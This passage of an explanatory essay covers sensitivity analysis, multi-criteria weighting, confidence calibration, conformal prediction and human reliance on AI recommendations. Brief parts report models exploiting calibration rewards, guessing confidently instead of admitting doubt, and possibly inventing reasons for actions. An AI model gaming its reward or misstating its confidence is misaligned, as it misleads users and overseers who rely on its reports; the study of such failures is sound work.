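This is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if $x_i$ were fixed. A second measure, the total index, adds the variance that $x_i$ causes in combination with other inputs. If the password is stolen half the time and the connection is open half the time, independently, each input has an $S_i$ of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The difference comes from the interaction between the two inputs, which one-at-a-time testing missed.

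Software can do this quickly. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) describes a program that trains several models without the user writing code, picks the best and displays both measures for each input. On a cheap laptop, the global analysis took 0.9 seconds for a model trained on 100,000 cases. Users can also click on a single case to see a LIME or SHAP explanation.

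Schuler demonstrated the tool on records of 891 passengers on the *Titanic*, and the results show that a global analysis can mislead too. LIME identified class and sex as the main factors for both a 19-year-old man in third class who died and a 17-year-old woman in first class who survived. The global analysis ranked class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard highest, and sex lower. Sex may have ranked lower because the program stores it in two columns, one for male and one for female. Varying the columns independently creates imaginary passengers who are both male and female, or neither, and the model's output for them means little.

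Somebody also has to decide how far each input may vary. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest analysis can produce an inconveniently wide range of results, for example from a large loss to a large gain, and that modellers may be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the output looks better. A company selling an AI2 system would face the same temptation when setting the limits on the user's controls.

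### Is this a way of explaining after all?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues are not alone in counting changes to the inputs as explanation, although Kott and colleagues offer AI2 as an alternative to it. Schuler calls sensitivity analysis an explainable-AI technique. Scholbeck and colleagues go furthest and argue that methods for interpreting machine learning are themselves a form of sensitivity analysis. They describe any such method as a function

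$$\Gamma(\hat{f}, \eta, D) = \Xi$$

which takes a model $\hat{f}$, some settings $\eta$ and a set of cases $D$, and returns an explanation $\Xi$ of how the inputs influence the output. LIME and SHAP fit this description, and so does the car buyer. Her cases are the versions of herself that she types in, her settings are which inputs she changes and how far, and her explanation is the list of cars that come back. She leaves the model unchanged and learns about its output afterwards, which makes this a post hoc explanation.

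Not everyone merges the two fields. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey with the same title as Rudin's, says that research on sensitivity analysis studies uncertainty in mathematical models and handles input data differently. But it too lists changing the inputs as a way to interpret a model. Kott and colleagues' paper makes the distinction even less clear by suggesting a software layer that would translate "generic explanations" into the decision maker's criteria.

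Their best reply is that they never objected to every kind of information about a model. They defined explainability as describing a system's internal mechanics in human terms, and the car buyer doesn't see those mechanics. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong also doesn't apply to her method, because every answer she gets is the model's own output for the case she entered.

Her conclusions from those answers are less secure. After three or four tries, she may decide that the system "cares about fuel costs", but that is also a simplified model, one that exists only in her head. It may fail for the next buyer, just as LIME's formula may fail for the next case, and LIME at least provides a measure of how well its formula fits.

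### Human criteria by another route

The weighted sum is hard to reconcile with the argument that led to AI2. Kott and colleagues warned against confining AI to the values and limitations behind human decisions, but MCDA scores everything the AI recommends on a handful of criteria that a person has named, and combines the scores with simple arithmetic. In Rudin's terms, the sum is an inherently interpretable model, a GAM whose curves are all straight lines, placed on top of a black box.

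A defender can answer that criteria limit what counts as a good result, not how the system finds one. People gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and the aim of winning, and it found moves that no grandmaster would have played. Similarly, an AI system might respond to the cyberattack in a way no operator has thought of, and the operator could still score that response for containment and its effect on the mission. That would keep human values without human limitations, as Kott and colleagues seem to want.

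This defence works only if the criteria capture an option's merits. Suppose the system favours isolating the machine because it has detected signs that this intruder usually returns a month later, and isolation would preserve the evidence needed to stop the second attack. A sum of two criteria about today's attack leaves out that benefit. The operator could add a criterion for preserving evidence, but only if she knows that evidence matters here, and to learn that she needs some account of why the system made its recommendation. The problem doesn't arise in chess because winning is the only aim and everyone can see who has won.

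The weighted sum may therefore be safer as a check on the black box than as the basis for the final decision. If the two recommend the same action, the operator can go ahead. If they disagree, she knows before she acts that either the black box is wrong or the criteria leave something out.

### What would it cost?

Kott and colleagues claim that AI2 does not reduce accuracy, but their paper reports no experiment. An experiment is hardly necessary for the interpretable part because, like LIME and SHAP, that part leaves the model unchanged.

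The actionable part is different because it can change the recommendation. When the operator's weight on containment drops below 2/3, the system stops recommending that she disable the application. This is a loss of accuracy only if disabling it was the right decision, which depends partly on what she values. To measure the loss, researchers would need cases where someone can judge afterwards which option best served the operator's aims. They would also need to test the system with real operators, who may reject good advice.

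Adjusting the controls also takes time. The car buyer can spend an evening on it, but an intruder may spread through a network while the operator is still adjusting weights. Before any attack, an organisation could agree on criteria and weights and work out at what points the recommendations would change. The operator would then only need to enter the facts of the attack.

### Mission-critical AI

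All five authors later wrote another paper on the subject with four others. *Toward Mission-Critical AI* (Linkov, Stoddard and colleagues, 2023), presented at a conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn, added "resilient" to "interpretable" and "actionable". One of the new authors, Petar Tsankov, runs LatticeFlow, a Swiss company that sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI models. The results below come from an announcement by LatticeFlow (2023), which has a commercial interest in showing that such tools are necessary.

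LatticeFlow examined a leading model for detecting aeroplanes in images. The direction the aeroplane faced made no difference, but changes in lighting made the model unstable, and its performance dropped to 75% over cities. This is also sensitivity analysis, but specialists did it in advance and varied the conditions in the picture instead of entries on a form. An average score over all the test images would have hidden the weakness over cities.

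In the experiment with the US Army, several AI models processed raw sensor readings and passed their results to a controller that steered a vehicle. Under environmental disruptions, the individual models seemed reliable and got only slightly worse, but the whole system's performance could get worse by a factor of 150.

LatticeFlow's announcement gives no unit for that factor, so it is hard to say how badly the vehicle drove. Errors adding up across models cannot turn a slight loss in each into anything like a 150-fold one. Suppose a system works only when all five of its models are right. If each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right about 95% of the time. If each slips to 97%, all five are right about 86% of the time. The system's failures nearly triple, from 5% to 14%, but each model's own errors have also tripled, from 1% to 3%.

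Several errors in a row can cause a collision even when a single error would not. Suppose, as another made-up example, that the controller can avoid an obstacle the model misses in one camera frame, but hits it after three misses in a row. If the model misses 1% of frames at random, the chance of missing any given three in a row is $0.01^3$, or 1 in a million. If it misses 5%, the chance is $0.05^3$, or 125 in a million. A drop in accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore makes collisions 125 times as likely. Real misses tend to come in runs, because whatever hid the obstacle in one frame usually hides it in the next, so the true multiple could be quite different.

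Testing each model separately has the same weakness as changing one input at a time, because it misses the damage that the parts cause together. Only a test of the whole vehicle can measure that damage. For AI2, this means that an operator who gets sensible answers from one model's controls has learned little about a system of five models.

Later evidence from ordinary software supports the general point. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) analysed 150 incidents in working systems built from several AI components and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure by where the components interact. It concludes that such systems fail in ways that their individual parts do not. In tests with deliberate faults, a combination of safeguards, including quality checks and barriers between components, cut average recovery time by 71%.

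### Has anyone used AI2?

Nobody seems to have published a trial of AI2 itself. Such a trial could give some operators AI2's controls and others a SHAP explanation or only a recommendation, then compare their decisions. Researchers have worked on several of AI2's components, usually without using that name.

Publications on combining MCDA with AI rose from 125 in 2020 to 322 in 2025, according to *Development in Multi Criteria Decision Analysis research* (Zlaugotne, 2026). Kott and colleagues offered MCDA as part of an alternative to explainable AI, but Zlaugotne describes these hybrids as a "black box" that explainable AI can make understandable to decision makers. Evidently, adding weights to an opaque model doesn't convince everyone that they understand the result.

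Djartov's (2025) doctoral thesis comes closest to serving the operators Kott and colleagues had in mind. It introduces a method that combines AI with multi-criteria decision-making for emergencies, when people have little time but remain responsible for the decision. He designed the method to organise information and reduce the mental effort of choosing, which addresses the problem of an operator adjusting weights during an attack.

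Chatbots could also help to set up the analysis. In *Utilizing Large Language Models for Supporting Multi-Criteria Decision Modelling Method DEX*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič tried ChatGPT and DeepSeek at every stage of a multi-criteria method. The chatbots helped substantially with collecting and organising criteria and gathering data about the options, but could not yet support the whole process. That help matters because a weighted sum leaves out any criterion that nobody thought to include.

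Svoboda gives AI more of the work in *Automating Cybersecurity Decision‑Making with AI and the Analytic Hierarchy Process*. The analytic hierarchy process derives weights from experts' pairwise comparisons of criteria. Panels of experts are slow and expensive, so Svoboda replaced them with seven GPT-4 personas. This could produce weights fast enough to respond to a cyberattack, but they would reflect GPT-4's approximation of security experts' priorities. An operator whose mission depends on the application would still have to change the weights herself.

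## How can confidence in an AI recommendation be measured?

Besides weights, AI2 needs a level of confidence for each recommendation. Kott and colleagues call this "user confidence" in their abstract, but their passage on actionable AI describes the confidence that the system "is placing on its recommendations". They also suggest deriving a measure of confidence from MCDA's weighted totals, so that confidence would depend on how far one option's total exceeds another's.

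### Three meanings of confidence

The refused loan shows how much these can differ. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $4,000 when one defaults. The expected gains and losses cancel out at a 20% risk of default, so the bank refuses anyone above that. The model estimates the applicant's risk at 40%.

- **The model's probability of being right.** If a refusal is right only when the applicant would have defaulted, this one has a 40% chance of being right.
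- **The user's belief that the model is right.** The loan officer knows about the applicant's better-paid job and thinks her risk is nearer 15%, so she has little faith in the refusal.
- **The margin between the options.** On the model's figures, lending to her would earn 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $4,000, an average loss of $1,000. Refusing beats lending by that amount.

So the refusal probably turns away someone who would have repaid, but it is still clearly the better decision if the model's estimate is accurate. A screen could correctly describe it as either "40% confidence" or "high confidence". If the officer's 15% is accurate instead, lending would earn $250 on average. For an applicant at exactly 20%, the margin is zero, however accurate the estimate is.

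Confusingly, designers also talk about calibrating the user. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for AI product designers, advises helping users "calibrate their trust" so that they know when to rely on a prediction and when to use their own judgement. That is hard if the model's probabilities are wrong, and the margin depends on those probabilities too.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. A single recommendation is either right or wrong, so researchers can only check calibration across many of them.

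The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, calculate it by sorting $N$ predictions into ten bins by stated confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

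The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the difference between each stated confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and averages the squares:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - a_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a security system makes 100 recommendations with 90% confidence in each, and 72 prove right. All 100 fall into the same confidence bin, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18. For the Brier score, each right recommendation adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.234. An operator who trusted the 90% figure would have expected 10 mistakes, but the system made 28.

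Bad luck can't explain a gap this size. If each recommendation had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the number of right ones in 100 would usually be within about 6 of 90. But a system with the same 90% chance would get 7 or fewer right out of 10 about 7% of the time, so an operator who has seen only ten recommendations can't be sure that the stated figure is too high. Kott and colleagues expect trust to grow from repeated use, but checking a percentage takes many uses.

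If the system had stated 72% each time, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.202. To see why the score improves, let $p$ be the true chance of being right. A system that states $q$ can expect a Brier score of

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on the stated probability, and it is zero when $q = p$. This makes the score a proper scoring rule, meaning that no stated probability has a better expected score than the true one. The second term reflects how uncertain the case is, given the information the system can use.

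### Calibrated but useless

A system that states 72% confidence in each of 100 recommendations has an expected calibration error of zero if 72 of them are right, but that figure doesn't help the operator decide which ones to double-check. A second system might make the same 100 recommendations but state 95% confidence in 60 of them, of which 57 are right, and 37.5% in the other 40, of which 15 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated and right 72 times. But an operator with time to check 40 recommendations would now check the 40 with low confidence and find 25 of the 28 mistakes.

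The Brier score and AUROC both reflect the difference. The Brier score is 0.202 for the system that always states 72% and 0.122 for the other. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the loan-default comparison. Here it is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. The first system scores 0.5 and the second 0.84.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. If past records show that recommendations given 90% confidence were right 72% of the time, software can replace the 90% with 72%. But relabelling can't make a system rank cases if it gives every case the same figure. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers well but underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, a fault that relabelling can repair.

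### Conformal prediction

A system can give a set of answers that is likely to include the right one, instead of attaching a percentage to a single answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, does this for any black-box model without changing the model. For example, if a model sorts security alerts into ransomware, phishing and false alarms, the operator might accept a 10% chance that the set leaves out the true type.

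1. Developers take 99 past alerts that they did not use to train the model and whose true types they know.
2. They score each alert by how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true type, so a model that gave the truth 80% gets 0.2.
3. They put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, with $n$ cases and an error target $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
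4. For a new alert, they score every type as if it were the true one, and keep each type that scores no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.75, the set includes every type with a probability of at least 25%. For an alert with a 55% probability of being ransomware, 30% of being phishing and 15% of being a false alarm, the set is "ransomware or phishing". The operator can provisionally rule out a false alarm but can't choose between the other two.

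The method works because of a simple fact about ranking. If the new alert resembles the old ones, its true type's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 old scores and itself. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true type. Writing $C(X)$ for the set and $Y$ for the true type, the guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

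This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model produces larger sets, and one that can't tell the types apart will often list all three. Technically, the assumption is that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect how likely the data are.

But the 90% is an average, and operators could easily assume it guarantees more. Suppose four-fifths of alerts are familiar and the set includes the true type for 95% of those, but for only 70% of the unfamiliar fifth. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, although the operator gets much less protection on the alerts that probably worry her most. The guarantee also doesn't mean that sets containing only "false alarm" are right 90% of the time. And the 90% is an average over the different sets of 99 alerts the developers could have held out, so any particular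 cutoff may give a long-run rate a few points above or below 90%.

Developers can set a separate cutoff for each group of cases if they know the groups beforehand and have enough examples. For a 10% error target, they need at least nine examples per group, because with eight the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. A useful guarantee for every individual case requires more assumptions about the data.

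### Getting a figure from a language model

The alert model calculates a probability for each type of alert, whereas a language model calculates probabilities for tokens and can word the same answer in many ways. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes three types of methods for getting a single confidence figure: reading the token probabilities, checking whether repeated answers agree, and asking the model how confident it is.

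**Token probabilities** are produced as a model writes its answer. A common way to turn them into a confidence score is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens and take the $T$th root, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. An answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. The score depends on the answer's wording as well as its truth. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question about which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. A measure based on token probabilities gave 0.82 to "Concave" but only 0.59 to "Concave lens", the same score as the wrong answer, "Convex".

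Reasoning before answering can also make a model's token probabilities overconfident. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to reason first, the token probabilities of its answers ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. The model usually settled on an answer in its chain of thought, so when it wrote the answer out, the token probabilities were close to 1 whether or not the answer was right.

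**Repeated sampling** means asking the same question several times and seeing how often the answers agree. If seven of ten attempts give the same answer, that answer's confidence is 70%. This works without access to token probabilities, which companies may not provide, but ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one. Answers can also agree and still be wrong, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. Some researchers therefore compare answers from different models, which often make different mistakes.

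**Asking the model** takes only a few extra tokens, and it is the only method that gives the user a figure directly in the conversation. The figures are coarse, because the model writes just one of the numbers it might have written. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes using the probabilities of the digits as well. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a version of this that looks at the first digit after the decimal point and represents each digit $d$ by the middle of its range:

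$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the model gives a 60% probability to writing 9 as the first digit of its confidence figure and 40% to writing 7, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. A user who saw only the written figure would see a number in the nineties or the seventies.

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found one reason, which is that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the preceding text when measuring token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer.

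| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have almost the same expected calibration error but err in opposite directions. After the bare question, they were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and after the original prompt they were too high in all 20. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the context clearly changed whether token probability or stated confidence ranked answers better. A claim that either measure is better therefore means little unless the researchers report the exact prompt.

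These errors are all substantial. An ECE of 0.3 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average, far more than in the security system example. The five models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang found the same effect of context in models of up to 72 billion. Kim and Kang also had models rate answers supplied to them. The models stated almost the same confidence in a correct answer as in a plausible wrong one, which suggests that stated confidence often reflects how reasonable an answer sounds. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request, though less in larger models.

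### Training models to state accurate confidence

Ordinary reasoning training gives a model no reason to admit doubt. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess can gain something and never costs anything, just as in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty:

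$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. This might seem to encourage the model to give answers that are sure to be wrong and state zero confidence in them, which would be perfectly calibrated. But if an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

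$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. That score is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so in theory the model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't work here because its penalties have no limit. An answer given with an honest 50% confidence would earn $0.5 - \ln 2$, or about −0.19, on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. Their experiments did not clearly show models exploiting such rewards, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that this happens on practical datasets.

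They used RLCR to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information needed to answer. Then they tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

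| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, separate model rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
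| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point, and on the other datasets its accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary training. The loss was much smaller than the 20-point legibility tax in the prover-verifier game, though the tasks and models were different. However, a version for mathematics, first trained on 500 sample discussions of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, was the best calibrated on mathematics but significantly less accurate on other subjects, possibly because training on the samples erased some of its earlier learning. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence stated in a model's reasoning.

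### How often do leading models guess?

A user who asks a chatbot a question often sees no confidence figure at all, and has to treat the fact that it answered as a sign that it knows. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how safe this is with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

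$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This measure is the share of questions a model got wrong out of all those it didn't get fully right. A model that answered "I don't know" every time would score 0%, and one that always guessed would score close to 100%.

Rates differ widely among leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

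These percentages leave out the questions each model got right, so they don't mean that half of Claude's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude got more questions right than Carbon, but leaving aside partly correct answers, about 79% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 93% of Carbon's. A user who can't check the answers might therefore prefer Carbon.

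Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The rate is only a rough substitute for calibration, though, because it counts "It was 1847" and "Possibly 1847, but I'm not at all sure" as the same mistake, even though the second would do a careful reader much less harm.

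### When new cases differ from old ones

All these figures come from past cases, so they can be wrong when later cases differ from those used to build or test the system, a problem called distribution shift. Kott and colleagues warn that people may use a system outside the conditions it was designed for because they have no alternative, and that a changing threat can also put it outside those conditions.

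Suppose a recession doubles every borrower's odds of default. An applicant whom the bank's model still puts at 15% now has a risk of about 26%, so the bank will approve her when, under its own rule, it should not. The model's ECE on last year's loans has not changed. Its ranking of borrowers is also unaffected, because everyone's odds have risen by the same factor, but a recession that hit builders harder than nurses would damage the ranking too. The wrong probabilities also make the margins wrong, since lending to her appears to earn $250 on average at 15% but actually loses about $300 at 26%.

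Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the new case's score is no longer equally likely to take any place among the old ones. The prediction sets don't necessarily grow when this happens, so the operator may get no warning. If an intruder makes an attack look routine, the model may give "false alarm" a probability of 98%, and the operator will see a set containing only that wrong answer. Developers can correct the cutoff if they know how the mix of cases has changed, but they may not know this when an intruder is disguising attacks.

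The last column of Damani and colleagues' table shows the effect for language models. RLCR's ECE was seven times as high on other datasets as on HotpotQA, though still the lowest of any method, while token probability was badly calibrated on HotpotQA and somewhat worse elsewhere. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* tested a method that combines sampling and asking by averaging the stated confidence of the attempts that agree on the most common answer. Calibration training cut this method's ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on the kinds of task used in training and from 0.31 to 0.18 on others, so the trained model was about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks as the untrained model had been on familiar ones. Agreement alone can fail without any sign of trouble, since a model may give an old tax rule ten times out of ten if the rule changed after its training. Low guessing rates may also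 not carry over to other tasks, since a model that declines to guess a date could still invent a reason for disabling an application.

The user's belief is the only one of the three kinds of confidence that can change before new outcomes come in. A loan officer who hears that the town's main factory is closing can immediately lower her trust in the model, while the bank may need a year or more of repayment records to detect the change. She can do this only if she knows what the model leaves out. Google PAIR describes a running app that warns users after 6pm that its route recommendations don't include data on street lights. That warning is more useful to a runner in the dark than a confidence percentage would be.

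## Do explanations or confidence scores help people know when to rely on AI?

A warning or a confidence figure is useful only if people make better decisions after seeing it. Ideally, they would follow an AI system when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Kott and colleagues propose a cruder rule, that people who disagree with the AI should follow it if it is right more often than they are. They see the challenge as convincing people to trust the AI over their own judgement.

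### When does it pay to overrule the AI?

For yes-or-no decisions, the rule is easy to prove. Let $b$ be the share of cases in which the person and the AI are both right, $x$ the share in which only the AI is right, and $y$ the share in which only the person is. The AI is right in $b + x$ of cases and the person in $b + y$, so if the AI is right more often, $x > y$. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the AI is right in $x/(x+y)$ of disagreements, which is more than half. If all mistakes are equally bad and the person knows nothing else about the case, she should follow the AI.

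In the earlier loan example, the officer and the model both judged 75 of the 100 applicants correctly. Only the model was right on another 15, and only the officer on another 5. The officer would get 90 right by always following the model, and 95 if she could tell who was right whenever they disagreed. She would still get the last 5 wrong, because she and the model make the same mistake on them.

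In practice she will fall short of 95. Let $t$ be the share of the model's 15 good corrections that she accepts, and $s$ the share of its 5 bad ones that she rejects. She gets $75 + 15t + 5s$ right, which is more than 90 only if

$$\frac{s}{1-t} > \frac{15}{5} = 3$$

So she has to be more than three times as likely to overrule the model when it is wrong as when it is right. Raising or lowering her trust in the model equally across all cases cannot achieve this. The required ratio also rises with the model's advantage. If only the model were right in 20 cases and only the officer in 2, she would have to be more than ten times as likely to overrule the model when it was wrong.

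Kott and colleagues' rule fails when the person knows something relevant that isn't in the model's data. Suppose that in 4 of the 20 disagreements the officer knows the applicant is about to start a better-paid job, and that she is right in all 4. If she overrules the model in those cases and follows it in the others, she gets 94 right. The operator who knows that a mission depends on a compromised application is in the same position. Kott and colleagues add that people making such judgements benefit from understanding the factors behind the AI's decision, which supports giving explanations.

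The rule also fails when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose the model would lend in all 20 disagreements, the officer would refuse, and the model is right about 15 of the applicants. Lending to those 15 would earn the bank $1,000 each, or $15,000, but lending to the other 5 would lose it $4,000 each, or $20,000. The officer should therefore refuse all 20, even though she will be wrong about 15 of them.

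### What happens when people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

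People did better with AI than without it (Hedges' g = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, a small effect). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

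One study in the review gave people the same kind of help with different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Another reason, as the officer's arithmetic shows, is that when the AI is much better than the person, it is right in most of their disagreements, so the person needs very good evidence to gain anything by overruling it.

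Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may want to focus elsewhere. But the finding rests mostly on comparisons between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and the results varied enormously. Experiments that give people the same AI with and without an explanation are better evidence of what explanations do.

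### Explaining a recommendation

Many such experiments had seemed to show that explanations help, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted 51% of fake reviews on their own and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone spotted 87%. With an AI that accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them recognise its mistakes.

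Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and paid them for accuracy. Each worker judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words chosen by LIME or by a person for the reviews, and short written arguments for the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version.

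On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights supporting the answer were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written the explanations.

Two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right, but for beer reviews and logic questions they also made people more likely to accept wrong answers. In the officer's terms, $t$ went up and $s$ went down. For book reviews, however, highlights supporting the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews that the AI got wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to people.

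Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the argument for the AI's second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, because when they doubted the AI's answer they still had to find the right one themselves.

People still liked the better explanations. On the logic questions, 63% of those who saw expert-written arguments adapted to the AI's confidence rated its help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. Customer satisfaction can therefore make explanations look effective even if they don't help people judge when to rely on the AI.

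### Letting people see the whole model

People could see an inherently interpretable model instead of highlights. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments to test whether this helps. The 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

The model was a weighted sum. Some people saw a version with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw a version with eight features. Half of each group saw the formula, and the rest saw only the prediction. All the versions gave the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

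People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by accepting the model's prices.

Showing people the formula did harm when the model made a large mistake. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because it counted each extra bathroom at full value. Everyone stayed too close to that price, but people who could see the formula stayed closer than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

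Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula no longer did harm. In a fourth, some people also saw a message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price further than people without the message, while seeing the formula made no significant difference.

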